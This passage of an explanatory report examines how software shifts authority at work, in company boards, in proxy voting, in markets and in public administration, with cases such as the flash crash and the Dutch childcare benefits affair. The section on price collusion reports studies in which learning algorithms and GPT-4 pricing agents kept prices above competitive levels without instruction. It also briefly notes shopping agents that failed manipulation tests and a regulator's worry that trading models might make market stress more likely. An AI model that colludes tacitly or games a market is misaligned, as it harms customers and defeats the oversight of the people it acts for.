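The evidence on workers' influence over their work in general is stronger. The Whitehall II study followed about 10,000 British civil servants and found that those with little control over their work were more likely to develop heart disease in the following years. The result held when personnel managers, rather than the workers, rated how much control each job allowed. But the study was observational and began in the 1980s, long before AI could have caused the lack of control, so it makes harm from algorithmic management plausible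 but does not measure it.

### Europe's rules for platforms

The EU's main legal response to software that manages workers is the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, which first deals with who the employer is. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the law presumes an employment relationship where the facts show that the platform directs and controls the worker, unless the platform proves otherwise. Those facts include automated monitoring and decisions, so a company cannot argue that a courier is self-employed just because no human manager gives her orders.

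The directive also requires a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account or end the contract. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems, and those staff must have the training and authority to override them and be protected from dismissal or discipline for doing so. On paper, that protection addresses Leiva's worry about penalties. Workers can ask for a review of significant decisions, and the platform has two weeks to reply. These rules on software cover self-employed people as well as employees.

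Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) adds that platforms may not monitor workers' private conversations, track them off duty or predict whether they will join a union. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing such systems. Consultation gives workers a say over the systems' settings, which reviews of individual dismissals do not.

A directive takes full effect only once each country writes it into national law, and until then a courier generally cannot rely on it directly against a private company. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and only four of the 27 EU countries met it, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). Europinione.it's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia.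 Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employee status. According to Human Rights Watch, eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft by late November.

The European Commission can take late countries to court, and in 2025 the EU's court fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a different directive, on whistleblowers. Most of the EU's roughly 43 million platform workers still lack the new protections. Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute quoted by Europinione.it, is not surprised by the delays but sees a serious risk that the Czech government will use the directive to weaken labour law in other sectors.

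### California's rules on discipline and dismissal

California's governor signed a narrower law, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate its output. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the employee that it relied primarily on the system, and describe the data about her if she asks.

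The corroboration requirement is easy to meet. The reviewer may use witness interviews or personnel files, but the law also accepts the data that produced the output. In the stopped-conveyor case, a reviewer could find the 34-minute gap in the scan log and corroborate the warning without speaking to the worker. That check would catch a miscalculation, but it would not show why the gap occurred.

The law does not define "primarily" either, but it partly makes up for this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The penalty is $500 per violation, so 300 unlawful dismissals would cost $150,000 if each counted as one violation. That is a small sum for a large company, although courts can also award punitive damages.

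California's law on workplace AI does not cover most of software's influence over a shift. Employers will have to involve a person before they dismiss someone, but software can still decide which tasks a worker gets and how fast she must work. A bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring, evaluations, promotions and job assignments, and would have applied to independent contractors as well as employees, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

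### What directors may leave to software

Company law limits who can direct a firm. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, every director must be a human being. German law requires the same of public companies' boards. Britain requires at least one human director and still allows other companies to fill the remaining seats, but an AI system cannot fill one because it is not a legal person.

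Software can have considerable authority over a company without legally being a director. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had given an algorithm called VITAL a vote on its board. Hong Kong law did not recognise VITAL as a director, but the firm's managing partner later said that the board had agreed not to make an investment unless VITAL supported it, which in effect gave the software a veto. Directors of a British company who made such an agreement would risk breaching their duty to exercise independent judgement.

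More often, directors take advice from software. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. This protection assumes that a person is responsible for the advice. If the finance director presents an AI system's forecast and vouches for it, the board is probably relying on the finance director. If a director pastes the board papers into a chatbot and votes based on its summary, it's doubtful that the summary legally counts as a report.

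Limits on how far directors can rely on what others tell them predate AI. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute oral presentation by the chairman and without reading the agreement. Delaware's Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent and that relying on the chairman's presentation did not excuse them. A board that approved a takeover based on a six-page AI summary of 900 pages, without asking what the summary left out, might be in a similar position. Directors now face less financial risk, because Delaware responded to the ruling by letting companies exempt them from paying damages for carelessness.

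Directors may also delegate daily management, including to managers who use software, but they must still oversee it. Delaware's courts expect a board to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to it, and to act on the warnings. Under this low standard, a board must know if its warehouse software is breaking the law, but it doesn't have to know who chose the 30-minute threshold.

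### Voting other people's shares

Directors answer to shareholders, and software has begun to shape how shareholders vote too. Asset managers invest their clients' money and vote on their behalf on matters such as executive pay and the election of directors. Most have relied on proxy advisers, firms that research these matters and recommend how to vote. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, dominate the business.

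J.P. Morgan Asset Management uses AI to help assess filings, gather data and summarise research on more than 3,000 American annual meetings, according to its *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). It stopped using outside proxy advisers' research in the United States on 1 April 2026, except where it has a conflict of interest or the rules require it to delegate. The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares* (January 2026) was correct in outline but suggested a larger role for the AI. It reported that the company had cut ties with proxy advisers and would use an internal AI platform, Proxy IQ, to help it vote.

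People still decide how to vote. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) assigns votes to named roles and committees, following written guidelines that staff can override if they record why. The bank has not entirely dropped outside firms, which still process its voting instructions and may decide some votes themselves, for instance on shares held only in certain index-tracking funds. Outside the United States, staff may still read these firms' research.

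The AI's smaller role still matters because there are so many votes. In 2025 the company voted on 100,672 proposals with 31 stewardship specialists, about 3,250 proposals for each. Portfolio managers share the work, and the guidelines settle many routine votes, but nobody can read everything. If a summary leaves out a director's business ties to the company they oversee, the person voting may never think to ask about them.

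The company's records could show whether this is happening. Its investment teams can vote differently from one another, and in 2025 the company's votes were split on 2,198 proposals, either because teams disagreed or because clients' accounts differed for some other reason. If that number fell sharply after every team began reading the same summaries, and the mix of proposals stayed similar, the summaries would be a likely cause.

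JPMorgan is trying to escape the influence of proxy advisers, who have real authority over companies without formal authority. Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, argues that these advisers gained power over company policy "without having to buy a single share of stock". Daly directs the division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that oversees asset managers. He concedes that the SEC contributed, because its past guidance encouraged managers to see following an adviser as legally safe. His account fits the current administration's campaign against the advisers, and shareholder groups dispute the claim that the advisers pursue political causes. But the mechanism he describes does not depend on their politics. Following an adviser helped managers vote on thousands of proposals, cost less than forming their own opinions, and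 protected them from blame. An AI summary already has the first two advantages.

### Senior managers, middle managers and suppliers

One view is that such tools strengthen senior managers at the expense of everyone below them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal too busy to investigate loses real authority to her subordinate, and scan data can reverse this. Suppose a site manager learns enough to judge his warehouse's decisions 90 per cent of the time, and scan data raise the figure for head office from 10 to 70 per cent. He effectively decides only when he knows enough and head office does not, so his share of decisions falls from 81 to 27 per cent.

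Software may also take over some of the supervising that middle managers do. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the consultancy Cognizant, told TechTarget that as the company's trust in its AI agents grows, it is moving from having people approve each transaction towards having them monitor the agents, with some agents checking others and deciding when to call in a person.

Technology does not always centralise control. In a 2014 study of about 1,000 American and European manufacturers, Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen found that plants made more of their own decisions where software gave their managers better information, and fewer where networks made it easier to communicate with head office. A warehouse system that shows a supervisor why the conveyor stopped lets him solve more problems himself, whereas one that reports only his team's scan rates to headquarters leaves him to explain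 those rates to his superiors.

The opposing view is that senior managers gain less than they think, because they come to depend on the software's supplier. Park's argument about commercial language models applies here, since a chief executive can change how the system behaves only within the vendor's limits. She can order a new threshold for time off task if the product has a setting for it. But if the vendor's model produces a single "performance risk" score, she may not be able to find out how much pauses in work count towards it. American courts are still deciding when vendors of hiring software are liable for its decisions, so the company may be held responsible for a score it cannot explain.

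How much an asset manager depends on outside suppliers varies with its size. JPMorgan could afford to build its own voting platform, though it may still depend on a supplier for the AI models inside it. In The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* (2026), Bryan McGannon of US SIF, a sustainable-investment association, expects other big managers with money to invest in AI to follow. He adds that AI could make it easier for new proxy advisers to enter the market, which would give smaller managers more suppliers to choose from. But if the new advisers all used the same few language models, a manager who switched advisers might still get much the same advice.

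Both views can be true of the same company. A chief executive with a live feed from 40 warehouses has more control over her site managers than her predecessors had. But if only the supplier can change how the feed measures a pause, she has less control over the rule she uses to judge them.

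## Who sets the outcome in markets where algorithms act for buyers and sellers?

When a market outcome comes from several sellers' algorithms reacting to each other, there may be nobody to ask to change it. In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were offering *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, probably because that seller had no copy and planned to buy the first seller's if a customer ordered one. Each rule made sense by itself, but together they raised both prices by about 27 per cent with every round of updates, and the book reached $23.7 million before anyone stepped in.

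Each bookseller had formal authority over its own price, but neither had chosen $23.7 million. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues see this as a general feature of groups in which people and machines react to one another. In *Human-machine social systems* (2024), they argue that one cannot deduce the joint result from the behaviour of the people or the machines alone. Firms have this problem too, but somebody in a firm has the right to change any of its rules, while a market participant can change only her own.

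### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly in what is now known as the flash crash. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch published an edited summary, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

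Prices had been falling all day because of the debt crisis in Greece, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-Minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The company left the selling to a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

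| Time | What happened in the E-Mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought some of these contracts, sell about 2,000; the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The same traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
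| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes |

High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold very little for long. As they traded the same contracts back and forth, volume rose, and the fund's program sold faster in response. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's target for the next minute would be to sell about 9,000. If the fast traders then doubled the volume by trading among themselves, the target would rise to about 18,000, although no new buyer had arrived.

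People at the company had decided how much judgement to give up. In an earlier large sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the program sold the same number in 20 minutes. The company's choice doesn't fully explain the outcome, though, because by 2:45 its program had sold about 35,000 contracts, while all the sellers of its kind together had sold more than 80,000, net of what they bought.

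*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concluded from records of individual E-Mini trades that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders tended to take the last contracts available at the best price just before it moved, which left slower participants with a worse price. The regulators based part of their account on an early draft of this paper, so the two are not independent evidence. The regulators' account also did not identify everyone involved. In 2015, five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders to move the price, intending to cancel them. The CFTC considered him significantly responsible for the imbalance between buyers and sellers.

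In the separate crisis in individual shares, people did take back control. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their systems to pause after a sudden price move so that staff could assess it, which meant judging whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Some firms offered worse prices, and a significant number withdrew. Others traded by hand but could cover only some shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold. Handing the decision to staff was prudent for each firm, but so many did it at once that hardly anyone was left to trade with. Customers' orders then met placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use, and some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades that evening.

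### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker avoids this by stopping trading for everyone at the same time. After the crash the SEC approved a trial in which a share stopped trading for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five. The SEC later replaced this with price bands outside which a share cannot trade. It also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market, which the flash crash had not reached. Since 2013 a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close has stopped share trading for 15 minutes. The fall on 6 May 2010 would have been large enough to trigger this halt.

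A longer trading halt gives people more control. In five seconds a trader can do little more than notice that something has happened. The Chicago pause seems to have worked mainly because selling pressure eased and more buyers' orders arrived, and the fund's program kept selling afterwards. In 15 minutes a fund manager can call her trading desk, learn that a program is ignoring prices and switch it off.

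Halting securities one at a time can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015 the exchanges halted trading almost 1,300 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade on an exchange). A fund's value depends on the shares it holds, so halts in some of those shares made it harder to tell what the fund was worth. In March 2020 the market-wide breaker halted all trading four times, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. Kirilenko and colleagues favour short pauses followed by an auction that restarts trading for everyone together. They oppose taxing fast trading because they expect the fast firms to pass the cost on to slower investors.

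### Warnings about AI trading

The program that set off the flash crash followed one fixed rule. Supervisors now worry about trading systems that learn, and especially about many of them learning the same thing. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, listed market correlations among the main risks of AI, according to Finadium's *FSB calls for review of existing regs as AI adoption accelerates*. Suppose ten funds each follow a model that recommends selling on one day in ten. The chance that all ten sell on a given day is one in ten billion if the models are independent, and one in ten if the funds all use the same model.

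In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that a model might learn that it makes more money during market stress and act to make such stress more likely. The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) October 2025 report looked at how authorities could monitor financial firms' reliance on a few outside suppliers (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). A-Team Insight reports that the FSB's next priorities include algorithmic trading and areas where market behaviour may become correlated.

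The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that systematic trading firms and large asset managers were early users of machine learning, for example to choose portfolios, and that firms also use AI in high-frequency trading. Banks are more cautious about using it for core financial decisions. The FSB treats AI agents as a newer source of risk, and Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that firms already use them for fraud detection and customer service.

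The FSB proposed 12 practices, including human oversight suited to how risky, autonomous and explainable a system is. It has since made them final, but they are not binding. Because they apply firm by firm, they cannot by themselves prevent correlated trading. Ten funds could each supervise their model perfectly and still all sell on the same morning.

By August 2026 supervisors were at least as concerned about other dangers. The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20 finance ministers about growing leverage (investment with borrowed money) and the risks of frontier AI models, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports warnings from Bailey and two North American regulators about high share valuations, borrowing by small investors and weak cyber defences. These warnings are about what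 could happen, and the flash crash, which involved no learning algorithms, is still a better guide to what happens when trading programs react to one another.

### How separate algorithms learn to keep prices high

Prices can also settle at a level that harms customers without a crash that draws attention to the problem. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing sellers whose prices were set by Q-learning, a simple learning method. Each algorithm kept a table of the long-run profit it estimated for each price it could charge next, given the prices both sellers had charged in the previous round. It usually picked the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and updated the table with the result. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

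The pricing algorithms set prices well above the competitive level. Profits were usually 70 to 90 per cent of the way from what sellers would earn under normal competition to what a single monopolist would earn. With three sellers the figure fell to 64 per cent, and with four to 56 per cent.

High prices are normally unstable because each seller can gain by undercutting the other. With the costs and demand that Calvano and colleagues used, two sellers charging the monopoly price of about 1.92 each earn 33.7 a round per 100 potential customers. If one cuts its price to 1.66, it earns 41.2 in that round. But if its rival then drops to the competitive price of 1.47 and the first seller has to follow, each earns only 22.3 a round. The price cut then loses money overall, because it gains 7.5 once and loses 11.4 in every round of the price war that follows.

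The algorithms had learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both gradually returned to the high price over the next several rounds. This punishment makes the result look like collusion. Algorithms that had merely failed to discover that undercutting is profitable would also have charged high prices, but they would have had no reason to punish a cut.

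The risk extends beyond shops. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that learning algorithms in simulated securities trading also earned profits above the competitive level without communicating.

### Petrol stations and language models

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to the authorities. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to rivals.

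In the 2020 version of the study, margins rose by 9 per cent on average at stations that adopted the software and had competitors nearby. Stations without local competitors saw no increase, which suggests that the software did more than help stations judge demand. Where two stations competed only with each other, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which would fit algorithms that needed time to learn.

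It would also fit station managers who took a year to trust the software. High prices may not require learning at all. If each station's software matches a rival's price cut within minutes, a cut attracts few extra drivers and neither station has much reason to make one. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite research in which differences in pricing technology alone weaken competition. The station study is therefore more convincing on whether adoption by both rivals raised margins than on how it did so.

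Critics of the simulations say the algorithms learned too slowly to matter in practice. In one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take about eight years for a shop that changed its prices every five minutes, day and night. The algorithms had also learned against each other. When Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) put algorithms that had learned to collude in a market with rivals they had not trained against, the collusion broke down and prices returned to the competitive level.

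Several later results weaken these objections. Hettich (2021) found that algorithms based on neural networks learned to collude much faster, although collusion disappeared as the number of sellers grew towards ten. Tsvetkova and colleagues report experiments in which learning algorithms colluded more than people did in small markets. They also report more collusion in markets that mixed algorithms with people, where the algorithm's rivals were not copies of it, than in markets of people alone.

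Language models avoid the long learning period because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two pricing agents based on GPT-4 in a market like the one in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. Each agent saw past prices and profits, kept its own notes and set a new price each round. Within 300 rounds the agents were charging more than the competitive price. The researchers analysed the agents' written plans and found that the concern they expressed about starting a price war contributed to the higher prices.

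Small changes to the instructions also changed the prices. Both versions told the agent to maximise long-run profit, but one added a warning not to undermine profitability and the other a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, and the first led to higher prices than the second. A shop manager could write either sentence without thinking about her competitors, and she would have no way of knowing that it had affected what customers paid. The market was still very simple, and both sellers used the same model in the main experiments, so the objection about matched algorithms still applies, though less strongly.

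### Why a rule about agreements fits poorly

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. It does not prohibit high prices, and a seller may copy a rival's price if the two have no agreement. This makes the law hard to apply as software takes over more of the pricing.

| How sellers come to charge high prices | Example | Is there an agreement? |
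|---|---|---|
| They agree on prices and use software to carry out the deal | Poster sellers on Amazon, one of whom pleaded guilty in 2015 | Yes |
| They give private data to one supplier, which recommends prices to all of them | Landlords using RealPage | Disputed |
| They license the same software, which does not share their private data | Hotels in Las Vegas | Not from the licences alone, according to a federal appeals court in 2025 |
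| Each uses its own learning algorithm | Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers | None to find |

RealPage sells software that recommends a rent for each flat. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that it used private lease information from competing landlords to recommend rents to all of them. The department later sued six large landlords in the same case. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a settlement under which its software may not use competitors' private data when recommending a rent, and any private data used to train it must be at least 12 months old. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty. In a separate case brought by tenants, landlords including Greystar, one of the largest, agreed in 2025 to pay more than $141 million in total.

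RealPage's customers could reject its recommendations, and how often they did so became part of the dispute. Former employees told ProPublica in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90 per cent, while RealPage has said that landlords accept fewer than half of its recommendations for new leases. An override rate is not enough to determine who leads. If landlords accept half of the recommendations to raise rents by 4 per cent and leave the other rents unchanged, average rents still go up by 2 per cent.

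Some states have responded by regulating the software. New York's law, in force since December 2025, prohibits landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of a program that collects and analyses data from two or more owners. Enforcers can therefore look at what the program does instead of searching for evidence that the landlords agreed to coordinate rents. RealPage sued on free-speech grounds to block the law.

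California's law, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It applies to any pricing method that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data. A violation still requires an agreement in most cases, but a lawsuit can begin with less evidence of one. The law also prohibits coercing a business into adopting the recommended price. Colorado's legislature passed a ban on rent-setting software in 2025, but the governor vetoed it.

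None of these laws would reach two sellers whose separate algorithms had each learned to punish price cuts. Any understanding between the sellers would exist only as numbers in the algorithms' two tables, and the managers might not know about it. A law could instead prohibit the resulting high prices, but a court would then have to work out what the competitive price would have been. It might also punish a shopkeeper who avoids cutting prices simply because price wars are expensive.

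### Agents that shop

Shoppers can now use software too, and an agent that compares hundreds of offers might make it harder for sellers to keep prices high. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works in a simulated market. AI agents acting for customers searched for businesses, asked questions and paid, while agents acting for the businesses answered and made offers. The data were all invented and mostly described Mexican restaurants and building contractors. For example, a customer might want a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking, and her agent would have to question restaurants to find one.

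The best models came close to the ideal result for customers, but only when the search system showed them the right businesses, and they did much worse as the market grew. Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering something better. A restaurant owner in such a market would gain more by replying faster than by improving the food. Neither she nor her customers would have chosen that, and the customers might never learn about a better restaurant that replied a few seconds later.

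Whoever runs the search system would also have great influence, because that system determines which businesses the agent considers. The agents did badly in tests of their resistance to manipulation, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Fail Manipulation Tests in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace Simulation* (2025).

### Did people notice their weaker agents?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people, who, unlike invented customers, could say whether they were happy with what they got. For a week in December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude buy and sell their own belongings. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents then negotiated with one another on the company's messaging system, and no person could step in or approve a deal.

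The experimenters ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants did not know about the difference. Only one of the all-Opus runs counted for real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

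In the mixed runs, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Across all four runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20. Haiku sold one broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. For someone who traded as much as the average participant in the real run, the price differences would total about $14 on roughly $116 of purchases and sales.

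Participants hardly seemed to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run.

However, that is weak evidence that people can't tell. The 17 to 11 split leans towards Opus, and if 61 per cent of people did prefer it, an experiment would need about 170 of them to have a good chance of detecting this. People also care about things other than money, and someone who got the bike she wanted may not mind having paid $10 more for it. But the participants saw the results of all four runs side by side before they answered, whereas an ordinary customer would see only her own deals.

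The instructions people gave had less effect than the model. People who told their agent to bargain hard did not pay less or sell more often. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in the interview. So people still influenced the outcome through the prices they set at the start. Anthropic sells both models and benefits if customers believe the more expensive one pays for itself. The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered to trade with colleagues. Strangers or companies might bargain harder, which could widen the gap between strong and weak agents.

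One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In an ordinary market, this would raise the question of whether he was liable for the purchase. Some writers also expect competition between such agents to eliminate human influence over the economy, but a week of trading among colleagues can't test that. The experiment does show that someone can approve of every deal her agent made and still have lost money because of the model that represented her.

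## Who governs when public bodies rely on algorithmic decisions?

Someone who dislikes what her shopping agent buys can switch to another, but a benefits claimant has only one benefits office, so she can influence its software only through politics and law. In a parliamentary democracy, voters elect a legislature, the legislature passes laws and keeps a government in office, ministers direct departments, and officials decide individual cases. The political scientist Kaare Strøm described this in 2000 as a chain of delegation. Each member of the chain acts on behalf of the one before it and answers to it, so a voter who objects to a refused claim can in principle trace it back to people she helped to elect.

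The chain of delegation works only if each principal can find out what the delegate did and act on it. An algorithmic system can be used at any link in the chain.

| Who delegates | To whom | Usual means of control | Where software can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Legislature | Elections | Drafting the laws that members vote on |
| Legislature | Ministers | Statutes, budgets, questions, votes of no confidence | Turning a statute into code, with choices that members never see |
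| Ministers | Officials | Instructions, appointments, audits | Scoring or ranking the cases that officials handle |
| Officials | Software and its supplier | Contracts, tests, overrides | Deciding cases that no official opens |

Software used low in the chain of authority can have effects that should be decided higher up. If a benefits office sends every claim that scores above 80 to an investigator, the cut-off works like a general rule and may affect more families than many regulations do. Parliaments can debate a regulation, but a contract manager and a supplier may set a cut-off in one meeting.

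### From the counter to the design team

In 1980 Michael Lipsky called officials who deal directly with the public "street-level bureaucrats". He argued that their daily choices about whom to help and how strictly to apply the rules effectively become the policy. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argue that computers have moved much of this discretion to people who never meet a claimant.

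Their main example is the Dutch system of student grants. In its early decades, officials often knew the applicants and had wide freedom to decide who got what. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car might conclude that the student could pay for his own education.

The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Each time it automated a step, it had to standardise the one before. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each student grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a detailed new law in 1986, staff only typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person looked at a case only if the student objected. Later, students began to enter their own data, and the remaining staff mostly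 maintained and linked the systems or answered questions.

Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. In the last stage, the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn the law into code have the discretion. They decide how to define vague terms and which agencies' records to link. For example, the grants agency's designers decided how its software would apply the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation.

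Suppose a benefits law reduces payments to people who share a "household". Caseworkers may disagree about whether a lodger counts, but each caseworker's choice affects only the few hundred people she sees, while the designer of an automated system makes one choice that affects every claimant in the country. Bovens and Zouridis see this as closer to making rules than to applying them, which makes it a question of political control. In the Dutch cases, ministers and members of parliament approved the budgets and the changes to regulations, but never openly debated whether they wanted agencies of this kind.

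The argument rests mainly on two Dutch cases, both with rules of the form "if this, then that", which are easy to program. Bovens and Zouridis do not claim that it holds for teaching, nursing or policing. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later extended the argument to agencies that use data science to decide where to intervene. Designers in those agencies may have less control than Bovens and Zouridis suggested in 2002, because the system derives the rule from the data and target the designers choose.

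### A system that most people accept

The other Dutch case, speeding fines, shows that the public can accept a system-level bureaucracy. Before 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine, and a judge made the final decision. Since then, cameras have photographed number plates and a central agency's computer has sent out fixed fines without human involvement. Bovens and Zouridis report that most people pay straight away or after automatic reminders, and that appeals are rare.

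Rare appeals are weak evidence that drivers accept the system, since a driver may pay a small fine just to avoid the paperwork. The system also treated people in financial hardship badly. An unpaid fine of €100 could rise to €150 and then to €300, and in 2015 the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the authorities for jailing people who could not pay. Still, the dispute was mainly about how the fines were collected, and few people wanted police officers to go back to judging speed by eye.

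The evidence on the quality of decisions is better. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that decisions in comparable agencies followed the law much more closely when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when it supported only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily for the rest. A caseworker with a partial answer on her screen may therefore do worse than a careful official or complete software. These findings apply where the rules are clear and the data accurate, and one or both of those conditions were missing in the two best-known failures.

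### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance, based on their estimates, and settles the account after the year ends. From 2013 it scored applications with a risk model trained on past cases, and staff checked the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

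The officials who did the checks could ask parents for documents, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they received no information about why the model had given a family a high score. They therefore could not correct the model or tell a parent what had looked suspicious.

The check became ruinous because of how the authority applied the law. Suppose a family's childcare cost €15,000, of which the allowance covered 80 per cent, or €12,000, and the parents could prove they had paid only €2,600 of their €3,000 share. Under a proportionate rule, the authority would count €14,600 of costs, allow €11,680 and reclaim €320. In such cases it reclaimed the whole €12,000.

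Its anti-fraud teams also investigated whole groups of parents. In 2014 they stopped payments to about 300 families who used the same childcare agency. People chose that agency as a target without needing the model, and the teams assumed that 80 per cent of a suspected group were cheating.

People inside and outside the authority objected early. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, began taking up the families' cases in 2014. In 2017 the National Ombudsman recommended compensation, as did Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, in a memo. The authority did not act on the memo, which became public only in 2020. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published what they found.

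Correction took years partly because the highest administrative court agreed with the authority. Until October 2019 the court held that the law required full repayment, so parents who appealed usually lost. Parliament had also demanded strict action against fraud after a scandal in 2013 over Bulgarian nationals who claimed Dutch allowances. A parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), blamed ministers, parliament, the courts and the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

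Affected parents are entitled to at least €30,000 each, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them. Palmen became the junior minister in charge of their compensation in December 2024. A 2020 law lets the authority take hardship into account. Since December 2022 the government has had a public register in which agencies describe their algorithms, and the data protection authority has coordinated algorithm supervision since 2023. In 2025 the government was planning to pay childcare providers directly from 2029, so that parents would no longer have to repay large sums.

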